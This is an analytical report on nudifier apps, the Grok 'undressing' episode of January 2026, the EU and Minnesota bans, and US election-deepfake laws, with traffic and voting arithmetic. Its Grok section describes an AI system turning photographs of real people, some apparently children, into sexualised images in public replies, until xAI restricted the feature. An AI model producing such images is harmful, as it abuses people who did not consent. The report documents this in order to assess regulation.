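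## Did action against nudifier apps and their suppliers cut the supply?

Removing an image doesn't affect the tool that made it, so some officials and campaigners have targeted nudifiers and the companies that help sell them. They have closed some sites, but the latest traffic count shows no overall fall in the trade. Indicator found that ten leading nudifiers had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the second half of 2026.

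The best evidence of a fall in supply comes from xAI's change to its own product. In a sample of pictures that Grok posted on X, about half showed people in minimal clothing at the end of December 2025, and less than a tenth did two weeks later.

### San Francisco's lawsuits

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudifying websites in August 2024. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22. Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office had served papers on eight defendants. Two had settled, and he expected default judgments against at least three others.

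Courts issue default judgments against defendants who never answer the suit, and those defendants may well ignore the judgment too, as Steve Kramer did after the fake Biden calls.

Eleven of the sites had shut, "at least in California". Some of them may only have blocked visitors who appeared to be in California and kept serving everyone else.

The 4 percent rise is weak evidence that the suits failed, because Indicator's comparison starts in about April 2025, eight months after Chiu first sued, and would miss any earlier fall. The rise does suggest that the market was not shrinking while the suits continued.

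The figures for one site hint at displacement. The main address of a well-known nudifier had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, so it had gained about a million. If that site was one of the ten, the others must have lost visits, because the whole group gained only about

10 million − (10 million / 1.04) ≈ 0.4 million.

The other nine would have lost roughly 600,000 between them. Some of their customers may have moved to the growing site after a closure or a block, but ordinary competition between sites would produce the same numbers.

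### What traffic estimates can show

Several groups have counted visits to nudifiers, but their totals are hard to compare. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found 21 million visits a month to 31 sites, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. The 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied had 18.5 million visitors a month, by one count.

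| Count | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Graphika, September 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors |
| 85-site study, mid-2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits |

The totals in the last column fall by more than half in two years, but this may not reflect a drop in traffic, because each group chose its own sites. The study with the most sites has a lower total than one with about a third as many. Some groups also counted visitors and others visits, so a customer who visited three times in a month would count once in some studies and three times in others.

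The institute's traffic figures come from Similarweb, which estimates visits partly by tracking a sample of internet users and scaling up. If such a company saw 1 visit in 5,000 (an invented figure), it would see 2,000 of 10 million visits, and chance alone would typically shift that count by about 45, or 2.2 percent. The estimated change between two such months would typically be off by about 3 percent, so a 4 percent rise could easily be chance. Chance could not explain a halving, however, and the October figures rule out a fall that large among these sites over those six months.

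The choice of sites can distort traffic estimates more than chance does. Suppose ten sites get a million visits each, then five close and their visits shift evenly to five new sites. Total traffic hasn't changed, but researchers who followed the original ten would report that it had halved. Researchers who picked the ten biggest sites at the end and looked back would report that it had doubled. Website counts also leave out people who use an app or run a model on their own computer.

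The sites' income is even less certain. The estimate of up to $36 million a year for the 85 sites was the first of its kind, and nobody has repeated it, so it is unknown whether their income has risen or fallen.

### Meta's adverts

In June 2025 Meta said it was building new technology to detect adverts for nudifiers. Indicator nevertheless counted more than 25,000 such adverts on Meta's platforms in 2025, at least 4,431 of them since 4 December. The latest audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), found 11,336 between February and early September 2026.

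That is about 2,100 adverts a month in 2025 and 1,600 a month in 2026, a fall of roughly a fifth. Both totals are minimums that depend on where and how hard Mantzarlis looked, so a difference this size is weak evidence of a real fall.

Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of the adverts in the 2026 audit. But people can see an advert before Meta removes it, and Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, points out that Meta has already collected the money for it by then. Meta replied that criminals keep changing their tactics to get round its checks. That is a poor explanation for the 5,909 adverts, more than half of the total, that promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. Meta could have caught many of these with a list of known offenders.

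Even blocking every advert for nudifiers would probably leave most of the trade in place. Indicator found that the adverts typically promote smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads, and some led to scams that never delivered a picture. The biggest nudifiers get new customers through referrals from pornographic sites and creators, and have many repeat customers. Blocking adverts could still keep nudifiers away from people who were not looking for one, such as a teenager scrolling through Instagram, but nobody has measured how many customers start that way.

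### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudifying apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy, two on each store, and turned on parental controls for one account on each. It ran 14 searches from each account, downloaded the first 15 results and tried them on AI-made photographs of women who do not exist.

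The stores blocked the most obvious search words, but the accounts could still download 135 apps that would undress a woman or put her in a sexual video. Parental controls made little difference because both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps to set age ratings.

The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These figures are very poor measures of nudifying because they cover everything the apps do. The average of 41 million downloads per app suggests that many people wanted something else, such as an ordinary photo or video editor. The $3.9 billion is more than a hundred times the yearly estimate for the 85 websites, which sell little besides fake nudes.

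The report had some effect. Three days after the researchers asked Apple for comment, the company added a ban on apps that generate NCII to its review guidelines and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google suspended the apps that broke its rules. But apps already on the test phones kept working after the stores removed them, so removal stops new customers but doesn't cut off existing ones.

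Nudifier apps that hide their sexual features are harder for app stores to catch. WIRED found more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as everyday services such as language lessons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the harmless version or the sexual one. An app-store reviewer who saw only the harmless version would have had no reason to reject the app. Apple removed 19 of the apps, and Meta said it had already banned the operator in 2025.

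*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) cites an earlier 2026 count of about 38 nudifying apps in the two stores. Later investigations found 135 and then more than 400, but the three searched in different ways and the last included websites, so the counts cannot show whether the problem was getting worse. They do show that the stores had not solved it by autumn 2026. Apple's new rules date from October, so only repeating the same searches could show whether the rules helped.

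### Card companies and Civitai

Pressure on payment companies, such as the attorneys general's 2025 letters, has led to a few policy changes, but no one has published a measurement of sales. Part of the difficulty is that a card network may not know which sites it serves. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some sites took card payments through PayPal, Telegram or cryptocurrency companies such as Coinbase, sometimes with another firm in between. In those cases, the customer's card statement and the bank's records might show only that firm.

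Civitai, a model-sharing site, is the nearest thing to a test. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, and its card processor cut it off over adult content. Users moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face, but nobody has counted how often people downloaded them before the ban and from Hugging Face afterwards, so the net effect could be anything from a small fall to a large one.

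### Regulators in Britain and Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company in 2025 about nudifying services that drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company soon blocked Australian users, which probably helped in Australian schools, where pupils had used the services on classmates. But the company could still serve other countries, and the Australian visits were equal to only about 1 percent of visits to the ten leading sites in Indicator's analysis.

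In Britain, Ofcom fined a nudifier's operator £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages, and another £5,000 for not answering its questions. San Francisco was suing the same company and expected a default judgment against it. Ofcom had to use a rule about children's access to pornography, so an operator could comply by checking ages and still sell fake nudes to adults.

In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures address the spread of images on platforms more than the tools that make them. The FTC's letters to 12 nudifier sites in May were also about removing images.

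### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the best available test of what pressure on one company can do. It posted its pictures in public replies on X, where anyone could collect them, and it belonged to a well-known company that regulators could find. Most nudifiers deliver their pictures privately, so researchers can count only visits.

X added one-click image editing to Grok in late December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users soon found that Grok would do the same to photographs of strangers. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused to make full nudes but would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes.

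Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a longer period. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made in 11 days and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder gives the results: 12,995 were sexualised, or 65 percent, which implies

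0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images.

That is about 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's figure, but the two groups used different definitions and covered different days. The estimate of 3 million also comes only from the finished pictures, so it may include pictures that people requested of themselves and pictures of people who do not exist. The estimate that about 23,000 images appeared to show children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Even if every picture was classified correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

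Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and some governments threatened to suspend X and Grok. By 9 January X had limited its image features to paying subscribers, although the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Victims and lawmakers called this limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

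Output on X did fall. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that about half of the images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with fewer than 10 percent in a sample from 13 and 14 January.

The second sample comes from the day of X's announcement and the day before, so either the subscription rule and other unannounced changes caused most of the fall, or X had switched on the new block before announcing it. The craze may also have been fading, but a fall this fast is hard to explain without changes to the tool.

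These are also shares, and the number of images probably fell further. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images a day before the changes, half of them in minimal clothing, and the subscription rule cut the total to 25,000. Then sexualised images fell from

0.50 × 100,000 = 50,000 to 0.10 × 25,000 = 2,500 a day,

or by 95 percent, while the share fell by 80 percent.

Some of the fall on X probably came from users moving to places where victims and researchers would not see the images. Grok's own website and its Imagine tool still allowed what X had blocked. AI Forensics also looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, five days after the announcement, and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). The sample is weak evidence of the total number of such images, and some of the pictures may have shown invented people.

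There is little later evidence. xAI says its image tool now has "rigorous protections", but it has started suing users it accuses of getting past them, so some people evidently do. Ofcom (2026) published its latest update on Britain's investigation in October.

These changes did not require a new law. Officials used powers they already had, but Apple was also threatening to remove the app and there was a great deal of bad publicity, so no one can separate the effects. The episode shows that a company can cut one kind of abuse within days when it decides to.

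### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota passed the first American ban on nudifier tools themselves. The state Senate approved it unanimously, and only one House member did not support it. Since 1 August 2026, the law has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users make a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this (Kosseff 2026, *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*).

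The liability is strict, so the state need not prove that the company knew or intended anything. Even a company with good safeguards would be liable if a user got past them.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, in an order of one sentence that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The law had been in effect for two months.

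Some people who dislike Grok think xAI has a good case. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the ban with Minnesota's earlier law on sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The judges said that law only just satisfied the First Amendment. The law covered only people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and it had exceptions for journalism, medicine and art. Masnick considers the new ban far too broad by that standard. Minnesota replies that legislators acted nearly unanimously against a harm xAI does not dispute, a point Judge Frank also made. The appeal may settle whether a state can punish an AI company without proving what the company knew.

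The law seems to have affected at least one company before the appeals court stopped it. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in the state because it feared fines. No dedicated nudifier is known to have made a similar announcement, and an anonymous operator abroad has much less reason to fear Minnesota's attorney general.

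### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban, an amendment to its AI Act, came into force on 2 December 2026. It is too new to have produced any evidence, but its wording addresses the problem that strict liability raises. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make fake sexual images of real people without their explicit consent. A provider of a general-purpose tool breaks it only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks adequate safeguards.

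| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | Liable if a user succeeds | Liable if the result was foreseeable and safeguards were inadequate |
| Largest penalty | $500,000 per violation | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces | State attorney general; victims can also sue | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; victims can also go to court |
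| Status in early December 2026 | On hold during an appeal | In force since 2 December |

For large companies the EU limit is whichever penalty is higher, and for small ones it is whichever is lower. A nudifier that takes €2 million a year could therefore pay at most

0.07 × €2 million = €140,000,

or less than four weeks' takings. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €700 million. The ban therefore threatens companies like xAI much more than it threatens the businesses that exist only to make fake nudes, unless authorities can also get those businesses off the internet.

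The European Commission seems to expect this. On the day the EU ban on nudifying apps began to apply, it sent requests for information to Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep such apps off their services. People can comment on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, said "we are stopping it at source", according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). That is true of companies that sell a service in Europe, but not of models that people have already downloaded. The AI Act also does not cover private individuals who use AI for personal purposes, so a schoolboy who runs such a model at home would be subject to criminal law instead.

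### Closed services and downloadable models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as xAI did. But such companies are not always careful. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of women into bikini pictures. Grok differed partly in its design, which let anyone request a picture in a public reply, where everyone, including the woman pictured, could see the result.

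The developer of a downloadable model has to act before release, as Stability AI did when it filtered pornography from the training images for one version of its model. Ding and colleagues add that models can sometimes produce abusive images even after such filtering, and that people have made tens of thousands of variants of open models for generating intimate images.

People use a nudifier through a closed service that its owner, a host or a court can switch off. But an owner who built the service on a downloadable model still has the model, and can reopen under another name once someone agrees to host it and process its payments. The owner loses customers and time when a nudifier closes, but the customers lose very little if they can easily find a rival through a search.

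Grok, a closed service, produced three million images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The ten leading nudifiers had about 320,000 visits a day in October 2025. Visits and images are not directly comparable, and most of Grok's images were milder than a fake nude, but one mainstream product seems to have reached the scale of the biggest specialist sites within days. Stopping mainstream companies from offering such features may therefore prevent more abuse than closing several nudifiers, and it is much easier to enforce.

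### Comparing places with and without a ban

If traffic companies broke down visits by state and country, researchers could measure the effect of these actions by comparing the places they reached with neighbours they did not. Several sites shut in California but may have stayed open elsewhere. Minnesota's law was in effect from 1 August to 2 October 2026 and then went on hold. The EU's ban applies in Austria but not in Switzerland.

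If visits to nudifiers from Minnesota fell much further in August than visits from Wisconsin, and then rose again after 2 October, the law would be a much more plausible explanation than chance or the school holidays. Researchers would also have to check for people who hide their location, since a Minnesotan who appears to be in Chicago would make the law look more effective than it was. They should count visits to dozens of sites, adding new ones each month by a fixed rule, and include Grok and the app stores' own download figures.

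Payment records would be better still, because they show what people bought. Card companies and payment processors hold these records, and Chiu's office could seek some of them in its lawsuits. If regulators published monthly totals, even without naming any site, researchers could see whether sales fell after each action and how long they took to recover.

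## Did state election deepfake laws change campaigns?

AI-made campaign adverts multiplied in 2026, when about 30 states had election-deepfake laws in force. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, puts the number of adverts made or altered with AI at 33 in May and 164 by early September. By 11 October, sponsors had spent $137 million on 220 such adverts, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). Campaign adverts ought to be the easiest deepfakes for a law to control, because campaigns put their names on them and employ lawyers who read election law, while a nudifier's owner can hide.

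Some but not all sponsors added the labels their states require. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between states that would show whether the laws were the reason sponsors added them.

### Bans and label laws

Most of the states with laws allow an election deepfake if it carries a label. A few ban some deepfakes near an election.

Minnesota has a ban. Under the text quoted by Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal appeals court opinion, a person commits a crime by sharing a deepfake if all of these are true:

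- The person knows, or reasonably should know, that it is a deepfake.
- They share it within 90 days before an election.
- The person it depicts did not consent.
- They intend to injure a candidate or influence the result.

In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. It also required state and local candidates who break the law to give up the nomination or office, an unusual penalty. Prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate the deepfake injures can ask a court to stop it.

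New Mexico lets many people enforce its label law. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, lists the attorney general, local prosecutors, candidates, the person depicted and organisations that represent voters. Indiana's label law allows only the affected candidate to complain. States also differ in what a complainant must prove. Arizona's requirements include clear and convincing evidence that the sponsor knew the content was false and meant to injure the candidate's reputation.

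A candidate who sues two weeks before an election needs a court order within days. But the two sides normally exchange evidence later in a case, so the candidate has to prove what the sponsor intended before seeing the sponsor's emails. Goldberg calls this a Catch-22, because waiting for the evidence means letting the advert run.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material and let candidates, election officials and government lawyers seek court orders against platforms that failed to comply.

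Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos under the name "Mr Reagan", sued the same day. In July 2024 he had posted a parody in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video site Rumble and X later sued too.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October and ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. His order on AB 2655, reproduced by Ballotpedia, permanently barred the state from enforcing that law against X and Rumble. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech.

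He did decide that about AB 2839. He wrote that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). A law of that kind survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than it has to. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, summarises why it failed:

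- California could have relied on fact-checking and on other people's replies, but went straight to censorship.
- The law allowed people to sue who could not have been injured.
- Its terms were so vague that the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.
- A compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

The last reason matters most to other states, because nearly all of them rely on disclaimers. But the plaintiffs were parodists, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) concerned a rule that covered their jokes. A law that covers only adverts by campaigns may fare better. California has one, AB 2355, which Kohls did not challenge. It requires political committees to say when AI generated or substantially altered an advert, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

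California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### Minnesota's ban

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Elon Musk's copy of the Harris video. The first ruling went against them, but no judge has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

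The appeals court held in February 2026 that Kohls could not sue because the law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and he had labelled his video a parody. Franson could sue because her repost carried no label, and the judges noted that a sitting governor and a US senator had found the video realistic. But the judges upheld the lower court's refusal to block the law because Franson, who had voted for it, waited more than sixteen months after the legislature passed it before asking the court to block it.

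The reasoning about Kohls makes Minnesota's ban narrower than it looks. The law has no exception for labelled deepfakes, but a clear parody label can take a video outside its definition of a deepfake. An "AI-generated" notice in small type might not, because a viewer could miss it.

The state had trouble proving that voters needed the ban. Its lawyers submitted an expert's declaration that free speech could not counteract deepfakes, but the declaration cited an article that ChatGPT had made up. The judge struck out the declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

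X brought its own case in 2025. A judge dismissed its claim that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The judge also denied X an early ruling because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss the amended version (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The courts have paused Kohls and Franson's case and may coordinate it with X's. Minnesota's ban was therefore in force for both the 2024 and 2026 elections, while California's was mostly blocked for both.

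### Few cases, mostly complaints

Before the midterms, few people had tried to use these laws. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that Michigan's law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over being falsely portrayed. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored the law, credits it with preventing worse fakes, but one lawsuit is too little evidence to tell whether he is right.

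More complaints followed during the campaign:

- **Oregon.** The secretary of state opened an investigation in July into adverts by a congressional candidate who had lost his primary. One showed a congresswoman and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing children. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) calls it the law's first test.
- **New York.** The state Democratic Party complained in August to the Board of Elections that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, was using AI in adverts without saying so (Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*).
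- **Texas.** Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat running for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

No conviction or fine has been reported under any of these laws. Some candidates have sent warning letters, with little visible effect. When a Democrat in Wisconsin told Representative Derrick Van Orden to stop posting fake videos of her, he answered with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

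### Adverts in states with and without laws

The table covers four adverts from the 2026 campaign, drawn from Solender, Goldin and Walker.

| Race | What the advert showed | State rule | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, US Senate | Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments | No label required | Added no AI label |
| Michigan, US Senate | Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Label required | Added written and spoken AI labels |
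| New York, governor | Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani chatting in a park | Label required | Added no AI label |
| Texas, lieutenant governor | Vikki Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" | Ban within 30 days of an election | Ran it before the window, later withdrew it |

The first two rows show what we would expect if a label law worked, and the third shows that a sponsor can ignore such a law. These are prominent adverts that reporters chose to cover, so they cannot show how common either response was.

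The Texas ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, which leaves most of a campaign uncovered. For the November election, that window opened on 4 October. By then Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, had used a realistic fake of his opponent, James Talarico. The Republicans' national Senate committee had made another, in which a fake Talarico recites his old social media posts and "AI-generated" appears in small type in the corner (The Express Tribune (2026)). Senator John Cornyn posted a video of a primary rival as a "show dog" on 21 January, 41 days before the primary, so it also fell outside the window. The video had no AI disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

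Goodwin argues that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, which would open the window about two weeks sooner. Patrick's campaign called its video "obvious parody". The campaign eventually took the adverts down, perhaps partly because of the complaint, although bad publicity would also explain it.

### Campaigns in 2024 and 2026

Campaigns used far less AI in 2024 than in 2026. According to PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that they had been wary of it because they expected the press and the public to react badly. If so, fear of a bad reaction held campaigns back more than the law did. Ballotpedia counted 21 states with election-deepfake laws at the start of 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June 2026, so AI adverts became more common as more states passed laws. The laws may still have had some effect, since video tools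 also became much better and cheaper between 2024 and 2026.

The Wesleyan researchers found in September that 69 percent of the AI adverts, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclaimers to the patchwork of state laws. The true share without disclaimers is probably higher, because the researchers found some adverts by searching for disclaimers. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI (Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*).

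About 51 of the 164 adverts had a disclaimer. The 69 percent without one include adverts from states that require labels and states that don't, so the figure doesn't show how many sponsors broke a law. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the adverts ran in states with label laws and 64 ran elsewhere. If 45 of the labelled adverts were in the first group and 6 in the second, sponsors labelled 45 percent of adverts where the law required it and 9 percent where it didn't, and the laws probably had a large effect. If the split was 31 and 20, sponsors labelled 31 percent in both groups, and the laws probably had no effect.

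### How much harm election deepfakes did

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the best-known analysis of AI use in that year's elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world. They judged that 39 had no deceptive intent. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. The other 39 were deceptive, but similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the tools used to make it.

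Their point about intent has held up better than their point about cost. In Roth and Gotsis's sample of deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race, most were not meant to deceive. Some of the 2026 adverts could not have fooled anyone, such as one in which the Tooth Fairy complains that she can't afford New York. But without AI, showing Ossoff in a beauty salon would have taken a lookalike and a film crew.

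Incident counts are a poor measure of the harm. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, recorded 453 political deepfakes worldwide in 2025, with a peak of 65 in February. Wesleyan found 220 AI adverts in American races alone by October 2026, so 453 is almost certainly a small part of the world's total. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Wesleyan includes adverts that use AI without faking a real person. Neither count measures how many voters saw a fake or believed it.

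No one has shown that a deepfake decided an election. Roth and Gotsis cite a study of elections in 11 countries in or around 2023 that found no decisive effect, but did find signs of weaker trust in information and politics. The effect of the midterm adverts was still unknown in late October 2026, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

That could be because the harm is small, because laws prevented it, or because researchers can't measure it. Measurement is certainly hard. Suppose 3 million people vote in a state, a fake reaches a fifth of them, and it changes the vote of 1 in 100 of the people it reaches:

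3,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 6,000 votes.

If a deepfake leads 6,000 of 3 million voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 12,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. But each candidate's share moves by only 0.2 points. To detect that change, pollsters would have to question about 500,000 people before the deepfake appeared and another 500,000 afterwards.

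Evidence other than election results can help distinguish between the three explanations. If the harm is small, deepfakes should have little effect on people even in experiments where everyone watches one. If the laws prevented harm, voters should see fewer deepfakes, or more labelled ones, in states with laws than in similar states without them. If measurement is the problem, experiments should find effects that polls miss.

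The experiments so far favour the third explanation, at least for reputations. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2024 experiment in which fakes damaged politicians without being very credible, and a 2025 experiment in which fake scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice did substantial damage. In the 2025 experiment, fact-checks greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. This supports Judge Mendez's view that California could rely on replies and fact-checking, provided the correction reaches the people who saw the fake. Goldberg points out that local races often have no reporters to write a correction.

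The explanation that the laws worked is weak for now. State laws cannot explain the finding in 11 countries, and in 2026 deepfakes were common in states with and without such laws.

### What labels do to voters

A disclaimer can hurt the candidate who uses it. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024), Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people political adverts with and without disclaimers modelled on state laws. People who saw a disclaimer rated the candidate behind the advert as less trustworthy and less appealing.

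So a label law might reduce AI adverts by making them less useful. It also gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, and where nobody enforces the law, candidates who comply do worse than those who don't. The experiment was run when AI adverts were new, and the penalty for labelling them may have shrunk as voters got used to them.

Labels may do less to protect the person depicted in a deepfake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some viewers who had read a warning and knew the video was fake still let it affect their judgement of guilt. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has told Axios that political deepfakes can persuade viewers who know they are fake. If that is right, the labels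 on the El-Sayed advert satisfied Michigan's law but undid little of the damage to him.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has a stricter ban than any American state. Since January 2024 it has prohibited deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. Its election commission looks for deepfakes and asks platforms to remove them, so candidates do not have to find each one and sue.

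In South Korea, the commission found 388 violations before the general election of April 2024 and about 10,500 before the presidential election of June 2025, roughly 27 times as many. The ban did not keep deepfakes out of the campaign, but the increase also reflects better tools, a different kind of election and possibly a more thorough search. The country had no comparable region without the ban, so nobody can say how many deepfakes there would have been without it.

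American states would struggle to copy the removal system. Judge Mendez's ruling on AB 2655 suggests that Section 230 prevents a state from ordering platforms to block election deepfakes. Television campaign adverts are easier to trace, so state officials could still monitor those and act without waiting for a complaint.

### Data that would settle the question

The Wesleyan researchers could answer much of the question by sorting their list by state and date. The fairest test would follow sponsors that advertise in several states. If the same group labelled its AI adverts in Michigan but not in Georgia, the law would be the likely reason. Comparing different sponsors is less reliable. Republican candidates or groups that support them ran 80 percent of the AI adverts on the September list, and their habits would be easy to mistake for the effects of state laws.

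Researchers could test Texas's ban by comparing the share of advert spending that went to deepfakes in the month before 4 October with the share in the month after, and doing the same in states with no ban. They should use the share because spending on all adverts rises near an election. If the share fell in Texas and rose elsewhere, the ban probably worked, and the size of the fall would show how much. If campaigns only moved their deepfakes to September, total spending on them over both months would barely change.

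Measuring the harm requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign voters to see a deepfake advert with a label, the same advert without one, or an ordinary attack advert making the same claim, then ask them a week later how they intend to vote. The ordinary advert is needed for comparison because attack adverts often mislead people without any AI, and a deepfake law can prevent only the extra harm caused by the fake. Election officials could help by publishing each complaint, the date they received it and what they did about it, starting with New York's complaint against Blakeman.
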